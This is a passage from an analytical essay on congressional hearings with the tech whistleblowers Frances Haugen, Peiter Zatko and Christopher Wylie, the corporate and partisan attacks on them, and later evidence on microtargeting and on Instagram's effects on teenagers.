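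The parties were nearly even on the two subjects Zatko knew best, though their examples differed slightly. The four senators who brought up Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter during the questioning (Durbin, Feinstein, Coons and Whitehouse) were all Democrats, while Republicans talked more about China. This was a difference in emphasis, not a disagreement, since Grassley, a Republican, had mentioned the Saudi case in his opening statement.

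Senators drew opposite conclusions about content moderation from an outside report that Zatko had commissioned on how Twitter dealt with disinformation and other manipulation of the site. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, quoted its finding that Twitter was consistently behind in acting against misinformation. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, called it an evaluation of Twitter's "censorship policies" and quoted its finding that its controls were "ad hoc and informal". Zatko corrected Cotton about the report's purpose but agreed that he had quoted it accurately. Both findings could be true of a badly run department, and each senator quoted the one that fitted his view of the company.

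Zatko gave the Republicans little support on censorship. Blackburn asked whether he had taken part in meetings where Twitter decided what to remove based on a user's politics, and he said he had never heard of such decisions. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether any policy stopped Twitter from coordinating its moderation with Facebook and Google. Zatko wasn't aware of one, and he agreed with Hawley that coordination was therefore very possible. But he had just told Hawley that he had no first-hand knowledge of whether it happened.

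Some senators tested Zatko's evidence more carefully than anyone had tested Haugen's. Blackburn, a Republican, established that he had not been on the calls in which Twitter allegedly misled the FTC, and had heard about them from colleagues who were. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that his address and telephone number were already public and asked what a foreign agent inside Twitter would gain. Zatko answered that an agent could look for someone with money troubles among the less visible people around a senator, such as aides and relatives. Both senators treated him with respect.

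No senator asked about spam accounts or the merits of Musk's case. Graham came closest when he asked whether Zatko would buy Twitter, which drew a laugh and the reply that it would depend on the price. The committee treated the complaint as a matter of security and regulation, while the press had often treated it as part of Musk's story.

### Agreement on the harm, less on the remedy

Senators of both parties welcomed Haugen and Zatko. They agreed that Instagram harmed some children, that Twitter protected its users' data badly and that the companies could not be trusted to report on themselves. But they disagreed about which posts the companies should remove. Klobuchar wanted Facebook to remove more falsehoods about vaccines, while Hawley thought Twitter had been far too willing to suppress a true story about Joe Biden's son.

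Support for some remedies crossed party lines. At Haugen's hearing, Thune promoted two bills. One, which Blackburn and Blumenthal supported, would let users avoid personalized ranking, and he had written the other with the Democrat Brian Schatz. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, suggested that he and Blumenthal settle their differences and introduce a bill together, and Blumenthal replied that those differences seemed "very minor". Lummis doubted that breaking up companies or regulating them as utilities was the answer, but she invited Haugen to send ideas for an oversight body.

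A year later, Blumenthal told Zatko that the country probably needed a new agency to protect privacy and security online. Graham said he was already designing one with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat he disagreed with about most things, and that Hawley would join them. He wanted companies to need a licence and answer to a regulator more like Europe's. Both parties had heard Zatko testify that Twitter feared the French privacy regulator more than the FTC, because one-off fines didn't bother the company.

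Graham and Klobuchar could vote for the same agency and expect opposite things from it, because the plans left open whether companies should remove more posts or fewer. Graham's agency would oversee content moderation, and people whose posts a company took down could appeal to someone outside the company. That would suit a Republican who thought Twitter removed too much. Klobuchar's complaint was about a false story that stayed up and, she said, led to an attack on a member of her family. A right to appeal removals would not have helped her.

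Many senators also used the witnesses to promote bills they had already written, but the witnesses did not always support those bills. Markey asked Haugen to endorse his ban on features that measure popularity, such as counts of likes. She replied that, according to Facebook's research, removing likes made little difference as long as comments remained. When Scott proposed requiring platforms to get a user's consent before applying an algorithm, Haugen worried that people would choose the more addictive version. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked whether breaking up Facebook would help. She opposed it because the same ranking problems would persist in each part. She preferred a specialist regulator, compulsory disclosure of research and a change to Section 230 that would make companies liable for their algorithms' choices, but support for these proposals was narrower than the welcome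 she received.

Klobuchar gave another reason why agreement between the parties produced so little, telling Haugen that there were technology lobbyists "around every single corner of this building". Blumenthal and Markey also blamed the industry's money. This would explain why even bills with sponsors from both parties stalled, but it is also convenient for legislators, who would otherwise have to blame themselves or their colleagues.

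### Later Meta insiders under Democratic and Republican chairs

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant on Instagram, testified in November 2023, while Democrats still controlled the Senate. Blumenthal chaired the hearing and Hawley was the senior Republican. Béjar had helped run a survey in which about one in eight Instagram users under 16 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. He had emailed Zuckerberg about such findings on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. Like her, he presented evidence about teenagers, and both parties received him well.

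Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025. That month Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which many conservatives had wanted. Republicans still held two hearings for Meta whistleblowers that year, although the announcement could have made them less interested in the company's critics.

The first was for Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025. Meta began arbitration against her, relying on a promise not to disparage the company that she had made in a 2017 severance agreement. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The ruling concerned the agreement and did not decide whether the book was accurate.

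Four weeks later she testified before a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley. She alleged that Facebook had developed censorship tools for the Chinese government while trying to enter the Chinese market, and had misled Congress about it. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". Hawley said the company was threatening her with $50,000 in damages each time she spoke about it publicly, and Blumenthal also criticised Meta. The legal action limited what she could say to promote her book, but it gave senators a second grievance against the company.

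In September 2025 Blackburn chaired a hearing with two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied the company's virtual reality products. They were among a group of current and former employees who had given documents to Congress with the help of Whistleblower Aid. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had discouraged or suppressed research into harm to children, which Meta denied. Blackburn and Klobuchar, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, both strongly criticized Meta.

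Congress continued to welcome Meta's whistleblowers after Republicans took control. However, committee chairs largely decide who testifies, and the Republican chairs chose witnesses on China and children, subjects on which Democrats had no reason to defend the company. These hearings are therefore little evidence of how Republicans would receive an insider whose main complaint was that Meta let false claims about elections spread.

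## Attacks on the whistleblowers and their measured effect

While senators treated Haugen and Zatko as credible witnesses, Facebook and Twitter gave reporters, staff and other politicians reasons not to believe them. Cambridge Analytica had done the same to Wylie in 2018. Critics said the whistleblowers knew too little, had a grudge, had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves or were working for a political party.

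Personal attacks on a whistleblower matter most when readers have to take the whistleblower's word. TIME noted in August 2022 that readers of Haugen's disclosures could see what Facebook's safety teams had written, whereas Zatko's disclosures relied largely on his reputation in cybersecurity. Wylie had documents about the data harvesting, but some of his other claims were based on second-hand knowledge.

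### Too junior to know

Facebook emphasised Haugen's short time at the company and her rank. Its director of policy communications, Lena Pietsch, said that Haugen "never attended a decision-point meeting with C-level executives" (Fox Business, *Facebook fires back after whistleblower claims*). Mark Zuckerberg's own post that day did not name Haugen (Fortune, 2021).

These statements were mostly accurate. Fortune's *Whistleblowers run Silicon Valley now* (2021) agreed that Haugen had not worked on child safety but said the people who wrote the leaked reports had. Vice's *Facebook Is Trying to Delegitimize and Discredit Frances Haugen* reported that another Facebook executive, Monika Bickert, compared her to a reporter who reads a colleague's story and then claims to be an expert. Bickert also said that one of the "stolen documents" was a survey of only about 40 teenagers who were already struggling.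 That was a better objection because it applied to the research, whoever had leaked it.

Samidh Chakrabarti, who had founded Facebook's civic integrity team, answered Pietsch by listing his own credentials. He had worked at the company for over six years, managed many people and led meetings with its top executives, and he found Haugen's proposals on regulation and transparency "entirely valid for debate". He was not vouching for everything she said, but he had the experience she lacked and evidently took her seriously.

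Cambridge Analytica made the same argument against Wylie. In a press release two days after the story broke, the company called him a former contractor and "not a founder" (Cambridge Analytica, 2018). Its acting chief executive, Alexander Tayler, added that Wylie was a part-time contractor who had left in July 2014 and had "no direct knowledge of our work or practices since that date", according to Mediaite's *Cambridge Analytica Acting CEO Responds to Allegations of Mishandled Data* (2018). Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, dismissed the whistleblowers in the Brexit part of the story as "peripheral", the BBC's *Vote Leave chief Dominic Cummings denies Cambridge Analytica links* reported.

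In April 2018, Wylie sent British MPs a point-by-point reply, *A Response to Misstatements in Relation to Cambridge Analytica*. He said that most of the early team were consultants, that his title was director of research and that he had worked exclusively for SCL and Cambridge Analytica until November 2014. The date he left is disputed, but on either date he had gone long before the firm worked for Trump in 2016, so he could not have seen that work himself. But he was there in June 2014, when SCL signed the contract for the Facebook data.

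Zatko had been Twitter's head of security, so the company could not easily dismiss him as junior. But some of his colleagues told TIME that he knew little about automated accounts, because they were not part of his security job. Zatko's lawyers replied that he had ultimately supervised the department that handled them. TIME attributed the disagreement to Twitter's messy structure, in which several departments claimed responsibility for the problem.

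### A poor performer with a grudge

Twitter mainly accused Zatko of being bad at his job. Its chief executive, Parag Agrawal, told employees that the company had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". Agrawal also said that Zatko had been accountable for much of the work he was now misrepresenting. This charge made Zatko look hypocritical, but by making it Agrawal also conceded that Zatko knew the subject. Twitter said in a statement carried by Good Morning America that Zatko's allegations and their timing seemed designed to "capture attention and inflict harm".

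According to emails in his complaint, Zatko made his central accusation before Twitter fired him, so resentment over the dismissal could not have prompted it. On 15 December 2021 he warned Agrawal of "numerous, and some significant, misrepresentations" in material for the board. On 4 January he called the documents "at worst fraudulent". Agrawal replied a few days later that the company was investigating the allegation, and Twitter asked Zatko for a detailed report. It fired him less than two weeks later, before he had submitted the report. He could still have been a poor manager, or have sensed that his job was in danger.

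Zatko was also accused of opportunism, but he hired Whistleblower Aid on 17 March 2022, about a month before Musk offered to buy Twitter, so the deal can't be why he first sought a lawyer. The deal may have influenced what he wrote later. In the opening pages of his July complaint, he accused Twitter of "lying about bots to Elon Musk", although he told TIME that he had never met Musk and had given him no information in advance.

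TIME spoke to eight current and former employees, who said many of his security claims matched their own experience. Some also thought he had exaggerated or left out context. One colleague said he was generally correct, wrong about lots of things and motivated by "a lot of sour grapes". It seems sensible to judge his motives and his accuracy separately, as this colleague did, since a resentful person can still be right about security.

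Zatko said he had expected attempts to "character assassinate me or make things personal". His lawyer, John Tye, argued that Zatko stood to lose money, because half his pay had been in Twitter shares, which fell by about 9% when the story came out. But Zatko had also received a large severance payment, so we can't infer much about his motives from his finances.

Weiss-Blatt compared Agrawal's message with what Facebook's executives had said about Haugen and found the same five elements. Both companies said the narrative was false and based on documents taken out of context, complained that the coverage distracted from important work, attacked the former employee's credibility, told staff to expect more headlines and be proud, and promised to defend themselves. She called this an emerging template. Because public relations firms recommend similar language in many industries, as she acknowledged,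 the resemblance is weak evidence that Twitter copied Facebook.

### Paid interviews about Zatko

On the day Zatko testified, the New Yorker published a report by Ronan Farrow that research firms had been offering Zatko's acquaintances money to talk about him. One message, which CJR quoted, described "a project regarding leadership in tech" and offered a "compensated phone consultation" of 45 to 60 minutes. According to SFist, a source told Farrow that one consultant wanted to know about Zatko's motives, his previous complaints and his "need for attention".

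Zatko said that he and his family were disturbed by what looked like a campaign to approach friends and colleagues "under apparently false pretenses". Twitter denied any part in it. The firms said their clients wanted the research to guide share trading. This is plausible, because Twitter's share price depended on whether Musk had to complete the purchase, and an investor could profit by correctly judging whether a court would believe Zatko. Someone who wanted to discredit him could also have used this explanation as cover. Farrow's report did not identify the clients.

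### Wylie's own company

More evidence supported the attack on Wylie's motives. Tayler said that Cambridge Analytica had obtained legal undertakings from Wylie to stop him misusing its intellectual property "while attempting to set up his own rival firm". Days later, BuzzFeed News' *The Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower Wanted His New Company To Work With Trump* described that firm, Eunoia Technologies, using emails, business documents and unnamed sources.

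By August 2014, Wylie was working at Eunoia with a former SCL data scientist, which seems to contradict his statement that he worked exclusively for SCL and Cambridge Analytica until November. Aleksandr Kogan had given Eunoia's data scientist a database of more than 50 million Facebook users, from the harvest that Wylie later exposed. In spring 2015, two Eunoia representatives met Corey Lewandowski, who soon became Trump's campaign manager, to discuss targeting voters. Wylie was not there, but one source said he knew about the meeting and its purpose. BuzzFeed News also quoted a message from late 2013 in which Wylie planned to make money first and use data for good later, because "evil pays more".

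Wylie's replies were incomplete. His lawyer told BuzzFeed News that Eunoia "has no data or assets", which could have been true in 2018 but did not answer the question about 2014. Wylie then told the MPs that he had received part of Kogan's data, for what he thought would be an academic institute, and had deleted it without selling it or using it for clients. He also denied joining a company that former colleagues had founded to work for right-wing candidates, but this did not explain why Eunoia's representatives had met Lewandowski.

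Cummings published emails suggesting that Wylie had also tried to sell Vote Leave a service like Cambridge Analytica's. Other critics asked why he had waited until after the Brexit referendum and Trump's election to speak out. In The Daily Beast's *Former Cambridge Analytica Guru Christopher Wylie Claps Back at Critics*, he said it was 2016 before he fully understood the impact of what he had helped create, and that Robert Mercer's money and lawyers had frightened him. He argued that people should encourage insiders to come forward even if they took part in the wrongdoing. In his submission to the MPs, he accepted some responsibility and pointed out that the Information Commissioner had confirmed he was not under investigation.

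Wylie's list of the accusations against him includes both that he was a part-time contractor for a few months and that he managed the data project and was therefore responsible for it. The second accusation, if true, means he must have known more about the project. BuzzFeed News concluded that its documents were sometimes unflattering to Wylie but did not cast doubt on his claims about the transfer of Facebook data. If anything, the documents supported those claims by showing that Kogan's data had spread to a second company without Facebook keeping track of it.

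### Haugen's donations and advisers

Conservative media attacked Haugen for her politics. On 4 October 2021, the day after she appeared on television, the Washington Free Beacon's *Top Democratic Operative Bill Burton Advising Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) revealed that Burton was helping with her publicity. The Free Beacon's editor wrote that Burton's role suggested "her argument is part of a broader Democratic initiative", according to Mediaite's *Right-Wing Media Seeks to Discredit Facebook Whistleblower*. A day later, The Daily Wire's *Facebook Whistleblower Is Leftist Activist Repped By Lawyer For ‘Whistleblower’ Behind Trump* covered her donations "to far-left Democrats", her past remarks about bias and her personal finances. It also noted that the founder of Whistleblower Aid had represented the anonymous official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

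Much of this was true. Haugen had given only to Democrats, but the donations were small. The Federalist, which called her a "partisan operative", counted more than 40 since 2015, totalling just over $2,000, or about $50 each. The Daily Wire gave the number of donations but not their total value. These outlets invited readers to infer from her politics that the documents were inaccurate, without having to show that they were.

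Facebook encouraged this line of attack. *Facebook's pushback*, a December 2021 Wall Street Journal report published by Fox Business, described how the company's Washington staff began calling conservative lawmakers and advocacy groups the day after Haugen went public, telling them that she was trying to help Democrats. Lobbyists later warned Democratic staff that Republicans cared mainly about Facebook's ban on praise for Kyle Rittenhouse, a teenager who had shot two people dead during unrest in Wisconsin. People in both parties who knew about the calls said Facebook wanted to stop Democrats and Republicans from uniting behind tougher rules. The company also considered suing Haugen, but decided that the public would think it was trying to silence her.

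The Journal based much of this on unnamed sources, and it had an interest in defending the person who had given it the documents. Its account also doesn't prove that Facebook caused the articles, since some conservative commentators were already suspicious of Haugen and anyone can look up political donations. David Bozell, who runs a conservative group, confirmed that Facebook had contacted him after she went public but said they had not discussed her.

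Haugen denied any partisan motive. She said that the problems in the documents crossed party lines and that she had met both Republican and Democratic lawmakers. Some Republicans seemed to agree. Senator Mike Lee told the Journal that "the documents speak for themselves". The National Review writer who told readers not to fall for an "ongoing whistleblower operation" distrusted Haugen and her supporters, but still thought that Facebook threatened its users' privacy and mental health.

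A viral image made the opposite accusation, that Facebook had planted Haugen as a fake whistleblower. *No evidence whistleblower Frances Haugen was planted by Facebook* (McCarthy, 2021) found nothing to support it. The partisan attack lasted longer. When Sarah Wynn-Williams was about to testify in 2025, the Washington Free Beacon's *Top Dem Operative Bill Burton Behind PR Campaign for Facebook Whistleblower* reported that Burton's firm was promoting her book too. A Republican chairman still gave her a sympathetic hearing.

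### Testing the partisan attack

Most judgements about whether these attacks worked are guesses, but Grow Progress, a company that measures how political messages affect opinion, tested the partisan attack on Haugen in an experiment. Berezin reported the results for the company in *Regulating Facebook*. In a preliminary survey of 782 people on 16 November 2021, about 44% wanted more regulation of Facebook and 41% did not, with essentially no difference between the parties.

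Over the next two days, the company assigned 1,199 American adults at random to six groups. One group read only a placebo, a message that should not affect opinions of Facebook. The other five read an attack on Haugen, followed by either the placebo or one of four arguments for regulation. Everyone then answered the same question, which offered two options for heavier regulation, one that included breaking up Facebook and one that did not. Berezin compared the share of each group that chose either of these options.

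The attack, which Berezin attributed to the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, called Haugen "a partisan activist" and repeated The Daily Wire's points about her donations, advisers and lawyers. Support for regulation was 10 points lower among people who read the attack before the placebo than among those who read only the placebo. The gap was 20 points among Trump voters, and Berezin found no real effect among Biden voters.

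Berezin gave no margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible because each group had about 200 people. If roughly half of each group supports regulation, the standard error (the typical size of the error from random assignment) is about 3.5 points for one group's percentage and about 5 points for the difference between two groups. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, so the true effect of the attack could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points.

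The results for Trump voters are less precise because there were fewer of them. Berezin did not say how many there were. The table assumes that Trump voters and Biden voters each made up a third of every group, or about 67 people.

| Comparison | Reported effect on support | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10-point fall | 5 points | 0 to 20-point fall |
| Trump voters | 20-point fall | 9 points | 3 to 37-point fall |
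| Biden voters | About zero | 9 points | 17-point fall to 17-point rise |
| Difference between Trump and Biden voters | 20 points | 12 points | −4 to 44 points |

On these assumptions, the attack probably reduced support among Trump voters, but the experiment can't show that it affected them more than Biden voters. The true ranges are probably a little wider, because Grow Progress weighted the answers to match the population, which usually adds some error. The extra error could make the overall 10-point fall indistinguishable from chance.

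The reported figures also suggest that the attack influenced some people who had voted for neither candidate. A 20-point fall among Trump voters and no change among anyone else would lower the total by 10 points only if Trump voters made up half the sample. Berezin nevertheless wrote that the attack worked only on Republican partisans.

The message also followed the personal attack with a demand that Congress reject Haugen's call for "burdensome government regulations", and that demand could have persuaded some conservatives by itself. A better test would have shown the attack to one group and the argument against regulation to another. Facebook was publicly saying that it wanted new rules, so the experiment tested the message of its conservative defenders, not the company's own.

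The replies that worked best with Trump voters were a statement by the Republican senator Roger Wicker about harm to children and an appeal to law and order that accused Facebook of breaking the law. According to Berezin, each completely reversed the loss of support for regulation. None of the four replies mentioned Haugen. People could apparently return to supporting regulation without anyone defending her against the charges, but Berezin did not report what they thought of her or whether they believed her claims.

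Every group that read a reply had read the attack first, so the senator's statement might have raised Trump voters' support by a similar amount even if nobody had attacked Haugen. Berezin concluded that the damage "wasn't durable" because a second message could erase it. But people read the two messages one after the other and answered straight away, so the experiment shows that a reply can offset the attack but doesn't show how long either effect would last.

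Grow Progress's partner in the research was the Strategic Victory Fund, a progressive political group that had a reason to welcome evidence that the attack was dangerous and that the right reply would defeat it. Random assignment limits how much that interest could distort the result, but a sponsor can still choose which messages to test or which results to emphasise.

The effect outside the experiment could have been larger or smaller, because some people heard the attack repeatedly from commentators they trusted and many never heard it. If anyone in the placebo group had already read the attack in October, the measured effect would be too small. Republicans were still more hostile to Facebook than Democrats in CNN's poll earlier that month, so weeks of attacks on Haugen had not made the company popular with them. The attack could still have worked by persuading people who disliked Facebook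 that regulation was a Democratic project. No comparable experiment seems to exist for the attacks on Wylie or Zatko.

### What happened to the three afterwards

Facebook never took legal action against Haugen, according to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, a profile by a group that supports whistleblowers. She became a full-time campaigner, and in 2022 she founded a non-profit, Beyond the Screen, joined the Council for Responsible Social Media and attended President Biden's State of the Union address as a guest. She published a memoir in 2023 and has done research with universities in Australia and Canada. Biden's invitation showed that Democrats thought highly of her, but it probably also made her look more partisan to Republicans who already suspected her.

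Wylie returned to fashion, an interest from before the scandal, when the clothing company H&M hired him in late 2018 to work on its use of data. The revelations about Eunoia evidently did not stop him from finding work, though he never became as prominent a campaigner as Haugen.

Zatko told TIME that his back was partly paralysed and that his doctor blamed the stress of the preceding months. Twitter had publicly called him a poor performer, but two federal agencies were still willing to trust him with security. In 2023 he became an adviser to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In 2024 he became chief information officer of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military research agency where he had worked a decade earlier.

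Less famous insiders have described much worse consequences. Yaël Eisenstat, Facebook's former head of election integrity, wrote an article in 2019 accusing the company of letting political operatives mislead voters through targeted advertising. HR Grapevine's *Meta & Twitter* (2025) reports her saying that her career then stalled for years. According to The Markup's *Whistleblowing While Black* (2024), former Twitter employee Anika Collier Navaroli first testified to Congress about the company's decisions around the attack on the Capitol under the pseudonym J. Smith, and a major news organisation wrongly reported that J. Smith was a man. She gave up her anonymity in September 2022, the month Zatko testified, and The Markup described the effect of going public as crushing.

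## Whether the claims survived later checking

Wylie's and Haugen's documents have held up well, but some of the conclusions the public drew from them have not. Few people outside Twitter have publicly checked Zatko's claims.

### What investigators found at Cambridge Analytica

The Information Commissioner's Office examined 42 computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct what Cambridge Analytica and its parent, SCL, had done with people's data. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported the results to Parliament in the office's closing letter on 2 October 2020.

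Denham confirmed the harvesting and found that Kogan's company had shared data on about 30 million registered American voters, or personality models derived from that data, with SCL and with Eunoia, the firm where Wylie worked next. Facebook's estimate of up to 87 million covers everyone worldwide whose data the app collected, so both numbers can be right. Denham also described a missed chance to stop the app in May 2014. Facebook refused Kogan's request for extended access because that would break the site's rules, but it let the app keep running for a grace period, and he went on collecting data to sell.

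She was much less impressed by what the firm could do with the data. The firm claimed in its marketing material to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which she thought might be an exaggeration. Its analysts mostly used free, widely available software, and she saw no sign that they had technology of their own. Their models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data had been used to build them, but she wrote that the predictions were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff also doubted the models and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

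Denham suspected that campaigners in the 2016 presidential election had used at least some of Kogan's data, but she could not trace specific data to a specific campaign. She also found signs that the firm had applied similar personality models to data from the Republican National Committee. These findings are far from showing that the data helped Trump win, but they don't clear the firm.

Denham was firmer about Brexit. The data that Kogan shared with SCL described American voters, so nobody could have used it in the referendum. Brittany Kaiser was partly right that the firm had worked for Leave.EU. Denham said it did limited work on the membership data of UKIP, an anti-EU party, although elsewhere in the letter she called this no more than initial enquiries. Earlier reports of possible Russian access to the servers were outside her remit, so she had passed them to the National Crime Agency.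 She found no further evidence of Russian involvement on the servers.

Several senior figures refused to be interviewed, and some devices were encrypted or damaged, so a lack of evidence on a point doesn't prove that nothing happened. Denham did not rule on Wylie's allegations about hacked material or about discouraging Black Americans from voting.

### Whether personality targeting changes votes

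Cambridge Analytica frightened people because of the claim that it could work out voters' personalities and use them to change votes. Researchers have since tested parts of that claim.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, asked British participants to rate ten real political ads from Facebook for persuasiveness on a scale of 1 to 5. The participants also filled in a questionnaire on openness to experience, the trait of seeking out new things. A language model had scored each ad for its appeal to open people. In two studies, with 440 and 804 participants, the ratings fell by about 0.07 and 0.08 points respectively for each standard deviation of mismatch between person and ad.

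The researchers acknowledged that this is a very small effect but argued that small effects add up. In their simulation, going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match pushed about 2,490 of every 100,000 people past the midpoint of the scale, and fewer votes than that can decide an election. But these people only rated an ad as persuasive, which is very different from changing their vote. The researchers also measured openness with a questionnaire, whereas Cambridge Analytica had to guess it from Facebook likes. Simchon and colleagues thought the firm's claims were "most likely exaggerated".

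Other experiments give mixed results. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), Matz and colleagues found that people were more likely to click on ads that matched their personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ads for trainers worked better when they matched people's openness or extraversion, but matching their conscientiousness or agreeableness made no clear difference.

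A study by Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues found that political messages targeted on a single attribute could be about 70% more persuasive than the best untargeted message, although the absolute effect was still small. Targeting on several attributes at once, such as ideology, age and moral values, added nothing. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," Rand told MIT News. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts tried a similar approach with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Their tailored messages persuaded people, but no better than the best generic one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points and that tailoring had no demonstrable benefit.

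Yet Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, call the benefits of microtargeting "well-established". The disagreement is partly due to different comparisons. Simchon and colleagues compared ads that matched a person's personality with ads that matched it less well, while Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with the best message for everybody. The second comparison better reflects what a campaign would gain from buying personality data, because the campaign could run its best general ad without that data. But the tests that found no benefit mostly used demographic and political attributes, so they don't rule out some advantage from targeting by personality.

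Evidence from real elections is thinner. In a strategist's test in Alabama in 2017, three voting districts received personality-targeted ads and three did not. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) cites this test as good evidence that the method works, but six districts are too few to show much, since they could have differed for many other reasons. Aggarwal et al. (2023) concluded from a large field experiment that even big digital advertising campaigns probably have only modest effects on who turns out to vote.

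*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that targeting mattered in 2016, though it concerns targeting by race and place instead of personality. The researchers recorded the ads that thousands of Americans saw in the six weeks before the election and matched them to official voting records. Some ads, paid for by groups that hid their identity, were meant to discourage people from voting. After adjustment for 35 characteristics, turnout was 65.9% among people who saw at least one of these ads and 67.8% among those who saw none. The gap was much larger among non-white people in mainly non-white counties of closely contested states, whom the ads targeted most.

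The researchers could not assign the ads at random, and they found no significant difference between people who saw the suppression ads and people who saw no political ads. Their results make it more plausible that someone used the tactic Wylie described. The results don't show that Cambridge Analytica, his former employer, used it, because the researchers did not study the company.

Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, so nobody can prove that personality targeting, or almost anything else in the campaign, made no difference. Eitan Hersh's doubts, which the senators had largely ignored in 2018, look reasonable given this research.

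### The "one in three" slide

The best-known claim in Haugen's documents, that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, was the title of a slide. The figure came from a survey of 22,410 Instagram users in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms* (2021). Very few of them answered the question on which the figure was based.

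According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, each user in the survey answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions, each about whether they had experienced a particular problem in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Those who said yes to at least one then answered more detailed questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it a lot or a little better, a lot or a little worse, or had no impact. Fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered the question about Instagram's effect for body image.

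*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), a public rebuttal by Facebook's head of research, reports that 22% of those girls said Instagram had made the problem better and 45.5% said it had made no difference. That leaves 32.5%, or fewer than 50 girls, who said it had made the problem worse.

With about 150 answers, the 95% range around that figure is roughly 25% to 40% from sampling error alone. The 10.5-point gap between "worse" and "better" has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the survey can't establish that more of these girls felt harmed than helped. The total uncertainty is larger because Facebook did not correct for who chose to respond.

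In its rebuttal, Facebook mainly objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems, and that the survey had asked for opinions without measuring whether Instagram caused anything. In its notes on the slides, Facebook called its own researchers' causal language "myopic". Both objections are correct, but The Wall Street Journal (2021) had briefly included the first qualification when it wrote that the slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues".

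Facebook's claim that Instagram did more good than harm on 11 of 12 problems had the same weakness as the slide, because it came from the same survey. If girls can't reliably judge whether Instagram worsened their body image, their answers about whether it eased their loneliness are unreliable too. Facebook's complaint about context was fair, because the slide just before the famous one was titled "Instagram Is More Likely To Make Things Better Than Worse".

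A similar correction applies to the claim in Haugen's SEC filings that 13.5% of girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. Raychoudhury wrote that among teenage girls who struggled with such thoughts, 38% said Instagram made them better and 49% said it had no impact. That leaves 13% who said it made them worse, which is almost certainly the same result. If so, the 13.5% is a share of the small group of girls who already had these thoughts, not of all teenage girls on Instagram.

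The percentages that Ted Cruz read at Haugen's hearing came from another study, which combined interviews with 40 British and American teenagers and a survey of more than 2,500. According to Raychoudhury, about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, or roughly 25 people, said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram.

The Journal responded to Facebook by publishing more of the research. The campaign group Fairplay, in *Research on Instagram and teens*, said that the documents showed no misrepresentation. The documents included a 2021 survey on appearance and social comparison with 50,590 respondents in ten countries. A sample of that size greatly reduces random error, but the survey still measures what users believe about Instagram's effect on them.

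The documents are therefore better evidence of what Facebook knew than of how Instagram affected its users. They establish that girls had told the company's researchers they blamed the app, and that the researchers had bluntly reported this to colleagues.

### Whether social media harms teenagers

Outside researchers still disagree about whether social media harms young people's mental health. *The effect of municipality-level social media use on youth mental health* (2025), a Norwegian study, summarises earlier findings. Surveys taken at a single point in time usually find a correlation of between 0.05 and 0.17 between social media use and depression, so use accounts for at most about 3% of the differences in depression between young people. Studies that follow the same people over time find a slightly weaker correlation. A recent meta-analysis of experiments found no consistent evidence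 of harm.

Averages can hide serious harm to a minority. The review *Connected but at Risk* (2025) reports that overall digital technology use explains no more than 0.4% of the differences in adolescents' well-being, but links particular patterns of use to depression, poor body image and suicidal thoughts. Many of the early studies only counted hours of screen time. An Australian study, *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026), notes that this measure combines very different activities, and that there is little robust evidence for setting an age limit.

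Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the most prominent case for the opposite view in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of that year's World Happiness Report. They argue that seven kinds of evidence, including experiments, surveys and corporate documents, show harm large enough to affect whole populations. Others find the natural experiments most convincing, which compare similar groups who got access to a technology at different times, such as students at American colleges that Facebook reached earlier or later. *The consequences of abuse, neglect and cyber-bullying* (2025) says that this research, together with studies of the spread of broadband in Europe, "seems to settle the matter".

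Evidence about early Facebook or broadband probably doesn't show how Instagram affected the girls in Haugen's documents. Facebook was then very different from Instagram today, and its first users were college students, who were older than most of those girls. Broadband gave people games, films and everything else online, not only social media.

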